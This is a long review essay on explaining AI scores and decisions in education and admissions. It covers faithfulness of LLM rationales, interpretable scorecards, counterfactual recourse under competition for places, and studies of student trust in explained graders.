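A university that uses a language model to score or sort applications might plan to ask it for reasons only when an applicant complains. An audit of simulated admissions decisions suggests that this plan could go wrong. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues created 30,000 synthetic applicants with realistic combinations of grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances, but no essays. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights acted as admissions committee members at 60 American institutions. In one set of runs, the models could answer only "admit" or "reject". In the other, they also had to justify the decision in up to five sentences.

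Requiring a justification turned some rejections into admissions and some admissions into rejections. Gemma and Mistral admitted fewer applicants, and Qwen admitted slightly more. When Llama gave only a decision, it admitted at most 2.4 per cent of applicants even at the least selective institutions, but it admitted plausible numbers once it had to give reasons. Some reversals may be due to the new output format rather than the reasoning, but this makes no difference to the applicant. If a model rejects her without giving reasons, and staff later ask it to decide again and explain, the explanation is for the second decision, which might be an admission.

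The models favoured applicants who were the first in their families to attend college or who qualified for a fee waiver, even when academic performance was equal. Nghiem and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants. Their regression results mostly show the opposite: both characteristics generally raised the odds of admission by less when the models had to give explanations. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear, but an office that tested its model for bias without asking for explanations would have to test it again with explanations included.

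The stated reasons broadly matched the models' behaviour. First-generation status appeared in 66.8 per cent of a large sample of explanations, fee waivers in 43.9 per cent and ZIP codes in only 5.1 per cent. ZIP codes also had far less influence than the other two in the decision-only runs. An administrator could learn something about what a model tends to weigh from thousands of explanations, even if she couldn't rely on any one of them. The researchers caution against treating the explanations as faithful, and these models are much smaller than those a university might buy in 2026.

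### Training a scorer to give reasons

If ordinary models' reasons are unreliable, developers could train a scorer to give better ones. Do and colleagues gave a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, the human score for every trait in their training data and had it write a one-sentence justification for each. They then trained a small scorer on the scores and justifications together. When the large model chose the scores itself, its agreement with the human raters was only .401, so it often wrote justifications for scores it would not have given. The small scorer learned from these examples how to justify a score, but they didn't show how the human raters had arrived at it. Yang and colleagues also gave the human scores to the model that wrote their training feedback.

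Learning to write rationales did seem to improve the model's scoring. Agreement was .711 with rationales and .664 in the same set-up without them. Learning to write rationales can improve the score even though the score comes first, because training on both adjusts the same weights. But another scorer that used no rationales reached .705, so the benefit over other good methods is slight.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, gave their model no sample feedback to imitate, though they used 50 samples to develop the criteria for judging what it wrote. Their model writes feedback and then a score, and reinforcement learning rewards it for both. If *s* is the human score, *ŝ* the model's score and *M* the length of the scale, the total reward is

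−|*s* − *ŝ*| / (0.1 *M*) + share of feedback criteria met

Another language model checks the feedback against yes/no criteria like those a teacher might use to judge a colleague's comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, a score that is one point off has a penalty of 1/0.4 = 2.5, while perfect feedback adds at most 1, so accuracy outweighs feedback quality on short scales. The scorer's agreement with human raters reached .803, and people who compared feedback on 240 essays preferred its feedback to that of a version trained on scores alone. This supports the researchers' concern that training only for accurate scores can let the feedback get worse.

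None of these training methods rewards a model for describing what drove its score. In the system by Jin and colleagues, the checking model sees the essay and the feedback, so it can check whether a comment is true of the essay but not whether it affected the score. Yang and colleagues reward feedback for resembling the sample feedback, which tests only whether it is plausible. Researchers often evaluate finished rationales in a similar way. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar the models' rationales were to the human raters' to find out why their scores differ. A model's rationale could read just like a human rater's even if the model based its score on the essay's length.

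When a model writes its reasons before the score, developers can test whether those reasons affect the score. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The size of the effect varied a lot from task to task. A developer could test an essay scorer the same way by replacing "the argument is poorly organised" with "the argument is well organised" and letting the model continue to the score. If the score stayed the same for most essays, the comments on organisation would have little influence on it. If the score rose, the comments would have some influence, but the developer would still not know what in the essay had led the model to write them.

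### Feedback that doesn't explain the score

A comment can be worth reading even if it had nothing to do with the score. Suppose a scorer gives an essay a 3 because it is short, and then writes that the second paragraph contradicts the first. If it does, the student has learned something true about her essay. She can check the comment by rereading the essay, without access to the model.

Do and colleagues distinguish feedback that tells a writer how to revise from a justification of the score she received. The two need different evidence. Finding out whether feedback helps students requires trials with students, and such trials are possible. *From Scoring to Explanations* cites an experiment in which automated feedback led teachers to take up their students' ideas as much as 24 per cent more often. Testing a justification requires changing the essay or the reasoning and seeing whether the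 score changes.

A university can mislead students by presenting feedback on an essay as the reason for its score. If the score depended on length, a student who reads "your score is 3 because the second paragraph contradicts the first" may fix the contradiction, submit an essay of the same length and get another 3. The comment about the contradiction would have been honest under the heading "suggestions for revision". Even good feedback can suggest more precision than the scores behind it have. Yang and colleagues collected expert marks on 34 narrow traits of Chinese schoolchildren's essays, such as the use of foreshadowing, and agreement between two trained experts averaged only .41. A model that writes a confident sentence about each trait therefore suggests more certainty than the experts' marks support.

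## Would a scorer built to be interpretable do better?

A language model's written reasons and a post-hoc attribution are both separate from the model they explain and may not match it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid this problem by using models they can follow.

Her central argument is that if an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one student in ten, students can't tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

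Rudin also gives a real example of a surrogate that may have used different features from the model it imitated. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

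The invented admissions model, with its scores of 4, 5, 7 and 10, illustrates her alternative. If *G* is 1 for high grades, *E* is 1 for a strong essay, and each is otherwise 0, the formula 3.5 + 4*G* + 2*E* is half a point off for each of the four types of applicant. It is therefore a slightly inaccurate explanation of the original model. But at a threshold of 9 it admits the same applicants, so the university could replace the original with the formula, which would then account for each score exactly.

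Rudin thinks such replacements often exist when the data consist of meaningful features. Many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately in one Florida county. A simple alternative is therefore worth looking for, though there may not be one for every task.

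### A scorecard whose reasons are exact

A scorecard adds a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a university uses this one to warn instructors that a student may fail, and flags anyone with 4 points or more:

| What the record shows | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two missed assignments | +3 |
| Quiz average below 50 per cent | +2 |
| No visit to the course website last week | +1 |
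| Attended a tutorial | −1 |

A student who missed three assignments, averaged 45 per cent on quizzes, visited the website and attended a tutorial gets 3 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 4 points, so the university flags her. With a quiz average of 50 per cent, she would have had 2 points and no flag. She can check both sums herself. The points also don't depend on the order in which they are added, so LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all give the same attributions if the baseline were a student with none of the four items.

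The explanation shows exactly how the score was calculated, but it doesn't establish that attending tutorials prevents failure, or that 3 is a fair number of points for missed assignments. Another scorecard might be just as accurate using different items. The same student would then get different reasons, and each set would correctly explain the score on its own card. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because a teacher can choose the card that makes the most sense. It also means that the student's reasons depend partly on which card someone chose.

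A computer can design the card from past records. One version of the task is to minimise

share of students misclassified + λ × number of items

With λ at 0.01, an extra item is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A card with five items and an 18 per cent error rate has a total of 0.23, so it is preferred to a card with twelve items and a 14 per cent error rate, whose total is 0.26. Finding the best card can require a lot of computation, though Rudin reports that newer algorithms can do it within minutes for a moderate number of features.

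Additive models relax the whole-number points. They compute

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *b* is a starting value and each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one feature. The risk could then fall gradually as the quiz average rises, instead of dropping by 2 points between 49 and 50 per cent. An instructor can read each curve off a chart. If two features interact, as grades and essays do in the admissions example, the designer can add a term for that pair.

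Vinitra Swamy, who had found that explanation methods disagreed about student predictions, turned to interpretable neural networks in her doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*. One of them, InterpretCC, picks a few features or named groups of features for each student and predicts from only those. With groups, a small network handles each one, so an instructor might learn that a prediction used a student's regularity and quiz results but not her video watching. This explanation is less exact than a scorecard, because the calculation inside each small network remains hard to follow. If the model uses all the data to select the groups, video watching could still have affected which ones it selected.

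### What does readability cost in accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models did just as well. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

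The results for students' coursework are similar. Swamy's thesis reports that InterpretCC gives concise explanations without sacrificing performance. In 2020, Doleck and colleagues compared deep learning with older methods on data from online courses and Quebec colleges, and found about the same accuracy. Priyadarshini, Martinez-Neda and Gago-Masague (2024) cite that study in *Admission Prediction in Undergraduate Applications*, but found that deep learning was more accurate on their own admissions data. They used 4,442 applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, and trained neural networks to predict which ones human reviewers had given the top score, which about half had received. The best networks were right 80.7 per cent of the time, 3.03 per cent better than the best older model.

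If that means percentage points, the advantage amounts to about 27 applications in a test set of roughly 900. It is also an uncertain measure of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, since some older methods, such as large collections of decision trees, are hard to follow. Priyadarshini and colleagues also mention a comparison of 13 models for predicting graduate admissions. Ordinary linear regression did best, but the comparison used too few applicants to be reliable.

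One of Rudin's policy proposals would produce better evidence by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task. A university could already ask a company that sells essay scores to report this.

### Scoring text with readable parts

Rudin's claim about accuracy is weakest for raw data such as images and speech, where she acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters. Essays are raw text and pose much the same difficulty.

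The traditional way to build an interpretable scorer is to compute readable features first and score from those. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes early scorers of spoken English that used features such as speech rate and vocabulary. These scorers were transparent, but their features were unlikely to cover everything about a candidate's performance. Hemenway and Wolfe used readable features in a surrogate model to explain an opaque model's scores, whereas in a feature-based scorer the features determine the score directly.

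Kim and colleagues use a language model to produce the features. Their system, AnalyticScore, is for answers of one to five sentences, such as an explanation of how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads many students' answers and lists 15 short statements that often appear in them.
2. A language model labels each new answer according to whether it fully, partly or never paraphrases each statement.
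3. A regression gives each label a weight, adds the weights and compares the total with a set of thresholds.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are three statements, and that a full match is worth 1.5, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0. An answer with one of each totals 2.0. If a total of at least 1 earns a score of 1 and a total of at least 2.5 earns a score of 2, the answer scores 1. An instructor who thinks the partial match should be a full one can change that label, which raises the total to 3.0 and the score to 2. The labelling model also writes a reason for each label, but Kim and colleagues discard these reasons because they don't trust such text to reflect the model's reasoning.

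Over ten questions, AnalyticScore's agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa) averaged 0.06 below that of the best opaque scorer, though it beat many others. That loss would be easier to accept for weekly homework that an instructor reviews than for a final exam.

The approach suits questions that many students answer similarly, because a correct but unusual answer may match none of the statements. Application essays would be even harder to score, because an essay about a food bank and one about a grandmother's illness may have no statements in common. Interpretable scoring is rare in large assessments. According to Kim and colleagues, none of the entries in a 2023 American competition to score open-ended mathematics answers met the organisers' criteria for interpretability, although several were nearly as accurate as human scorers.

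### Readable features can be poor measures

Priyadarshini and colleagues reduced each applicant's essays to measures such as word count, reading difficulty, emotional tone and the ratio of one-syllable to longer words. For one essay, LIME showed that this ratio raised the predicted chance of a top score. They interpreted the ratio as giving insight into the applicant's communication skills and critical thinking. Although the ratio is easy to understand, it hardly measures critical thinking.

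Rudin could fairly reply that readability makes such a feature easy to spot and remove. That works for a syllable ratio or a semicolon count, but it is less reliable when each feature looks harmless. In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Domingue and colleagues (2019) applied logistic regression, a relatively interpretable method that adds weighted features, to 283,676 application essays and predicted applicants' gender and household income with high accuracy. Even a readable scorer could therefore favour wealthier applicants, and an admissions office would need income data to detect this.

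A readable model can also be a bad basis for decisions. The University of Texas at Austin used a logistic regression system called GRADE to help staff review doctoral applicants. GRADE predicted admissions decisions from past ones and could show how much each feature counted. According to Priyadarshini and colleagues, the university dropped it because its training data were out of date and it worked against campus diversity.

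Dividing a score into better-named parts would help only if a model could measure those parts. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used language models to divide writing scores into narrower subtraits, so that students and teachers could see more detail. The automated subtrait scores correlated only modestly with human ones.

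### When there are too many parts

A person can check a long sum without understanding the model. AnalyticScore has 45 weights, one for each of the three possible labels on its 15 statements. That is far more than the seven or so items people can hold in mind, although Kim and colleagues limited the number of statements partly so that people could still take over each step.

Correlated features make a long sum harder to interpret. Suppose an essay scorer adds 3 points for every 100 words and subtracts 1 point for every five sentences. Adding five sentences that total 100 words raises the score by 2 points, but a student who sees the negative weight might conclude that writing more sentences lowers her score. Each weight gives the effect of changing one feature while the other stays the same.

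Decisions from some large models can still be explained briefly. Rudin describes a lender that refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as a short credit history combined with a bad past debt. The lender can show a rejected applicant the condition she met. This works for rules that list separate grounds for refusal, but an essay score built from dozens of small additions usually has no single decisive ground.

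### A readable total with an unreadable part

The Duolingo English Test, which universities use to judge applicants' English, combines a readable structure with language models. Duolingo (2025) divides writing into four parts in its technical manual and gives an example of an automated feature for each:

| Part | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | How close the response is to the question, according to a language model's numerical representations of both |
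| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | The share of advanced words |
| Grammar | The average depth of the sentences' grammatical structure |

Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai set out the principle behind the design in a 2026 report, and Huang and colleagues summarise it. A language model's rating can affect the total only through the part it belongs to, so the company can measure how much each part contributed. If the four parts counted equally and each ran from 0 to 6, a coherence rating 2 points too low would lower the average by only 0.5 points. The same error by a model scoring the whole response would lower the score by the full 2 points.

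Accuracy does not seem to have suffered much. Duolingo reports a correlation of .85 between its automated writing scores and human ratings, compared with .87 between human raters. The comparison is a little uneven because the first figure uses the average human rating when a session had more than one, and averages are usually more stable. The figures don't support the manual's inference that the scorer gives the parts the same weight as human raters do, because different weights can produce similar totals.

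The design limits how much the coherence rating can affect the score, but it doesn't explain the rating. A test-taker could learn that coherence lowered her score by half a point without learning which sentences were responsible. The coherence model might also respond to spelling and punctuation. When Huang and colleagues altered the internal values of their 25 language models, the change associated with spelling and punctuation was the most effective general way to raise a score. Those models were small and nobody had trained them to rate coherence, so Duolingo's may be less sensitive to them. If it did lower the rating for misspellings, the same mistakes could count against a writer under both vocabulary and coherence. Duolingo could check by adding spelling errors to a response and seeing whether the coherence rating fell.

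An admissions office would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Quantifying Holistic Review*, propose an applicant score with three readable parts, for academic performance, essays and extracurricular activities. Their system uses language models to help produce the essay part, and they tested it only on synthetic data. If the essay counts for 30 per cent of the total, and an applicant's essay gets 60 when the average is 80, the office can truthfully tell her that an average essay score would have given her 6 more points. But if she asks why her essay got 60, the office must again rely on attributions and written rationales, with all their problems.

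AnalyticScore also relies on a language model, but uses it to produce labels that people can check. An instructor can read an answer to see whether it mentions bamboo, without knowing how the model reached its label. The model's labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, at .90, .72 and .81 in three subject areas. An essay score of 60 is much harder to check because it combines many judgements, and the instructor would have to mark the essay again to form a view.

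## Can a rejected applicant act on an explanation?

An applicant can receive an exact explanation of her score and still be unable to act on it. If a scorecard adds two points for applicants whose parents attended the university, someone whose parents did not can see why she fell short, but she can't change where her parents studied. She lacks *recourse*, a change that a person can make that would alter the outcome.

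Counterfactual explanations seem to offer recourse, because each one names a change that would have led to a different result. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), organisations that want to use them say they are easy to understand. But a counterfactual only describes the model. As Wachter and colleagues point out, it can be true even if nobody knows what causes what. It gives an applicant recourse only if it also meets four conditions:

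- She can change the feature.
- She can afford the change and complete it before the next deadline.
- The change brings about the improvement, and doesn't merely tend to accompany it.
- The model and the cut-off stay the same until she applies again.

### Features are not actions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses examples from credit to argue that these conditions often fail. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income. She could find a better-paid job or wait for a raise. A new job resets her length of employment, so if the lender counts that too, she could follow the advice and be turned down again. Waiting for a raise increases both her income and her length of employment, so she may need a smaller raise than the lender said. If the lender never mentioned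 length of employment, she can't know which route is better.

Admissions advice can go wrong in the same way. A student who is told that higher grades would have helped might switch to easier courses and lose as much for course rigor as she gains for grades.

Another problem is that methods searching for the smallest change usually measure size by how much each feature varies in the data, not by how difficult the change would be for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. To find out how difficult a change would be for an applicant, an institution would have to ask about her health, family and plans, which she may reasonably prefer to keep private.

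Advice can also fail if an applicant does too much. A credit model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have stayed for five. If an essay scorer rewards length only up to 600 words, an applicant told only that her essay was too short could write 800 and gain nothing.

### Searching for actions instead of altered inputs

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching directly for the action that takes the least effort, taking its side effects into account. In the paper's example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, which gives 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual explanation, she would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

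Suppose that people like her save 30 per cent of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would add $3,000 to her savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. The raise in the ordinary counterfactual was two and a half times as large as she needed, because it was calculated with her savings held fixed.

Side effects can also make the recommended change too small. If an essay scorer gives higher scores for more words but lower scores for more sentences, a student who follows advice to add 100 words will probably add sentences too, and gain less than the advice implied.

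Karimi and colleagues also separate features that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. Applicants cannot directly change their credit score, but it may rise if they save more. A grade-point average also changes only indirectly, so useful advice would name the course or study habit to work on. Other features, such as birthplace, cannot change.

The researchers compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks. Advice from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. But the researchers calculated these differences from their own estimates of how the features affect one another,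 and they acknowledge that the true causal relationships are rarely known. The problem is harder for essays, because nobody has an equation for how a year of wider reading would change the values that a language model computes from a student's writing.

### Forty applicants for ten places

A lender with enough money can approve everyone who meets its standard, but a university has a limited number of places. Suppose 10 places remain and the cut-off score is 9. The university tells 40 rejected applicants that a stronger essay would have raised their scores to 9. All 40 improve their essays, apply again and score 9. At least 30 of them will still be rejected, and more if new applicants take some of the places.

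Each of the 40 applicants had received a true counterfactual, because she would have got in if she alone had written a stronger essay. But it did not correctly predict what would happen if she improved her essay, because the other 39 had received the same advice.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, define the cut-off for *k* places as the *k*th highest score, so it depends on who else applies. If there are ten places and five newcomers score 10, only five places are left for the 40 applicants with a 9, and a lottery would give each of them a one in eight chance. Fonseca and colleagues simulated this competition over 50 rounds, with successful applicants leaving and new ones arriving. Following the advice led reliably to success in only a few of the settings they tried. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) uses a similar simulation,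 but makes applicants more likely to give up after repeated rejections or when the advice requires large changes.

Better advice cannot create more places. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, which gives university admissions as one example, derives a ceiling on how many rejected applicants can succeed. If a programme admits a share α of its applicants, and the numbers stay the same, the share of rejected applicants who can get in next time is at most

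α / (1 − α)

A programme that admits 10 per cent of its applicants could admit only about 11 per cent (0.1/0.9) of those it rejected, even if it gave them every place in the next round.

In Jabbari's simulations, which used income, credit and synthetic data, advice aimed at the old cut-off worked hardly better than no advice. This is partly because the people accepted the first time, who all score at or above the old cut-off, compete again in the simulations. Most admitted university students do not apply again the next year, so rejected applicants would mainly compete with newcomers, and the advice might work somewhat better.

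Advice to aim above the old cut-off worked better in the simulations, but each applicant who succeeded took a place from someone else. Jabbari also tried advising only some of the people who could reach the old cut-off. In one synthetic dataset, advising all of them raised the success rate only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent and more than doubled the effort spent on failed attempts. A university would find such selective advice hard to defend. In one of the income datasets, 84 per cent of the eligible men received advice but only 67 per cent of the eligible women did.

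Many applicants also cannot reapply on the same terms. A borrower can often return to the same lender in six months, but a rejected high-school senior will usually start at another college in the autumn. If she reapplies, it will generally be as a transfer student, and her college grades will probably matter more than the essay she wrote in high school.

### Longer sentences or better writing?

Suppose an applicant who can reapply learns that longer sentences would raise her essay score. She could join her existing sentences with "and" and gain points without writing any better. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in calling this *gaming*, a change that raises the model's prediction but not the quality it predicts. *Improvement* raises the quality itself. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as another result of the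 gap between features and actions, because people find an easier way to change a feature than the one the institution expects.

Gaming can also make the advice stop working. If many weaker writers lengthen their sentences, long sentences no longer indicate good writing, and a model retrained on the new essays will give them less weight. Applicants who followed the advice may then be rejected again. König and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about unobserved influences, advice to change only the causes of quality avoids this problem. Their guarantee does not cover advice to change mere signs of quality.

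They tested this in a simulation based on real data about college students, in which the model accepted applicants who seemed likely to earn above-median grades in their first year. Each simulated applicant had one feature that affected those grades and another that only reflected them. The researchers then retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases were applicants who had followed the advice. For applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, the retrained model's acceptance rate was about 81 percentage points lower than the original model's. The drop was about 80 points for causal methods like that of Karimi and colleagues, which look for the easiest way to change the prediction whether or not the applicant improves. The rate did not fall for applicants whose advice aimed at real improvement.

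The researchers had deliberately made the feature that only reflected grades easier to change, so these drops show how badly such advice can fail but don't measure how often it fails. They also kept the cut-off fixed. Real improvement would therefore not have won places for the 30 applicants left without one, although their writing would have improved.

Evidence from essay scoring suggests that gaming could work. Kumar and Boulanger's style scorer gave higher scores for sentence fragments, so a faithful explanation might have led a student to write more of them. The score also rose when Kumar and Boulanger varied a student's verbs. That may well have reflected better writing, but the score alone can't show whether it did. An admissions office could test such advice by giving the original and revised essays to human readers who don't know which is which. If the revision raises the model's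 score but the readers don't prefer it, the advice probably teaches applicants to game the model.

### Counterfactuals for students

Recourse should be easier to provide in coursework than in admissions, because one student can succeed without taking another's place and a student warned early may have weeks to act.

*KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) presents a counterfactual method for knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. When the prediction is a wrong answer, the method looks for a small set of earlier wrong answers that would have reversed it had they been right. It favours topics close to the target on a map of 1,175 mathematical concepts, then puts them in order for study. For one student struggling with leap years, it suggested odd and even numbers, remainders, calendar cycles and multiples. The older methods also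 suggested magic squares and statistics tables.

The researchers compared their method with DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues on 200 answer histories from students who had got more than 45 per cent of their answers wrong:

| Method | Counterfactuals that reversed the prediction | Past answers changed, on average | Changes that turned a right answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTCF | 93% | 50 | None |
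| DiCE | 88% | 76 | 50% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 72.5% | 67 | 62% |

Kim, Lee and Kim use "actionable" to mean the zero in the last column, and their method guarantees it by forbidding such changes. They apparently did not use DiCE's option to restrict changes in this way, so the comparison probably understates how well DiCE can do.

A student still could not follow the counterfactual, because she cannot go back and correct 50 answers, about a quarter of her history. She can study those topics now, but the model's output for a different past doesn't show how much she would learn. The study used only computed measures and involved no students. The researchers plan a user study of whether the method helps people learn.

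*An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (Cavus and Kuzilek, 2024) compared counterfactual methods on data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. The models used 42 weekly counts of clicks on the course website to predict whether 2,296 students would pass a science and technology course. This study too assessed the methods only with computed measures, such as how many features a counterfactual changed and how closely it resembled real students' data.

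The results do not show clearly which method a university should choose. In the detailed comparison, a method called NICE, which starts from similar students, did best on nearly every measure. Yet according to the conclusion, another method, MOC, produces more plausible counterfactuals that change fewer features. MOC also produced 23,321 counterfactuals for one model, compared with 419 from NICE, and a tutor would have to decide which of them to show.

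Timing is a more basic problem. The click counts run from four weeks before the course to week 37, near the end of its nine months. By the time a model has all 42 counts, it is too late for a student to click more in week 3. Even during the course, she could add clicks without studying, by opening and closing pages, which might change the prediction without improving her chance of passing.

### What to tell an applicant who has no recourse

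If an applicant has no recourse, the university can still tell her what counted most against her. Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with the principal reasons that American lenders must give. A counterfactual usually points to whatever is easiest to change, while a principal reason can be something the applicant could never change. If the university mentioned only changeable features, it might hide that the decision depended mainly on something outside her control, and she could blame herself for a rejection she had good grounds to challenge.

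A university should also avoid explanations that sound like promises, such as "With a stronger essay, you would have been admitted." According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender would then have to approve anyone who made the changes named in its explanation, even if its model had since changed. A university with 10 places could not keep such a promise to 40 people.

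A more honest letter might read: "Your essay score counted most against you. We had 10 places left for 50 applicants, and we cannot say whether a higher score would be enough next year." The letter could also explain how to report an error and whether she may apply again, with any suggestions about her writing under a separate heading. If the university knows that she could not have changed the decision, it should tell her, so that she can put her effort into applying elsewhere.

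## Do explanations help students, instructors and admissions staff?

An honest explanation of a rejection can still leave the applicant confused, so universities need evidence of how explanations affect the people who read them. Researchers have measured whether people like an explanation and whether it helps them trust the model, understand it better, make better decisions or learn more. Liking and trust are the easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but they matter least to someone whose score is wrong.

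### Readable explanations are popular

In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) had language models turn the output of LIME and two counterfactual methods into short written advice with a chart. The advice concerned predictions of whether students would pass an online course. The researchers recruited 114 university students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and told them the explanations were about their own performance. Participants saw four explanations at a time, three from iLLuMinaTE and one in the underlying method's usual format, and preferred one of the iLLuMinaTE explanations 89.52 per cent of the time.

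Participants chose one of the iLLuMinaTE versions over the usual format about 90 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have given 75 per cent, so the preference is clear but weaker than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Participants also rated the usual format less useful, at 3.59 out of 5 compared with 4.18 for one of the iLLuMinaTE versions.

The students mostly preferred how the explanations were presented. The language model worked from the output of LIME or a counterfactual method, so if that output misdescribed the prediction, the more readable explanation would have misdescribed it too.

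The researchers also asked participants what they would do the following week, such as attempt more problems. They then raised the corresponding measures in the course data and reran a prediction model. Predicted performance improved by 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the underlying method, but no student had actually done anything differently.

### What changes students' trust?

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory programming course. Students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 marked their answers and wrote feedback. Of these students, 81 first read a statement about the autograder and took a quiz on it. With each question, they also saw how accurate the autograder had been and how many student answers the researchers had tested it on. The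 other 74 students learned only that an AI was grading them.

Afterwards, both groups rated on a scale from −2 to 2 how much they agreed with a list of statements. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| Statement, in short | With information | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | .03 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | .08 |
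| I am satisfied with the autograder overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | .61 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | .80 |

The information seems to have made students think the autograder was more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to let it grade their exams. Even the effect on perceived accuracy is uncertain, because the researchers compared the groups on nine statements. If the information had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of at least one *p*-value below .05. Students had also read that the autograder was about as accurate as human graders, so some of them may have just repeated this.

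It is also unclear how far the autograder could be trusted. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80 per cent on at least 20 student answers per question. If a grader marks 16 of 20 answers correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

None of this information explained a particular mark. Both groups received the same kind of written feedback on their answers, so the trial tested only the effect of general facts about the grader, the kind a university could put in an FAQ.

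*The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) tested a general explanation of an essay scorer and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially the gap between the grade a student expected and the one they received.

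*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, by Hsu, Li and colleagues, describes a related experiment by Kizilcec in a college course where students graded one another and software corrected the grades for bias. Among students whose grades were lower than they expected, both too little and too much explanation reduced trust. Explanations of admissions decisions would go mainly to rejected applicants, many of whom would also have expected a better result.

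By contrast, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference poster, reports that telling people how SHAP works increased their trust in a language model that scored essays. But a general account of SHAP doesn't show a student whether her own score is right, so it could increase her trust in a poor scorer as easily as in a good one.

People can also judge a less accurate model to be just as fair. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed 1,047 students in Germany a decision tree that predicted whether a student would drop out. Some saw a tree with two levels and others one with up to five. A note gave the tree's accuracy as either 95 per cent or 65 per cent, which means seven times as many mistakes. Students noticed the difference in accuracy but rated the less accurate trees just as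 fair.

Students rated simpler decision trees as slightly fairer, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They were judging a hypothetical system in a survey that took about six minutes. A student wrongly labelled a likely dropout might care more about the tree's accuracy.

### Do people understand the model better?

Lünich and Keller measured only whether students felt they understood the tree, and people can feel this without being able to say what a model would predict. Students who said they understood the tree also tended to call it fair, but this is partly because one of the statements used to measure fairness was that the reasons for the prediction were understandable.

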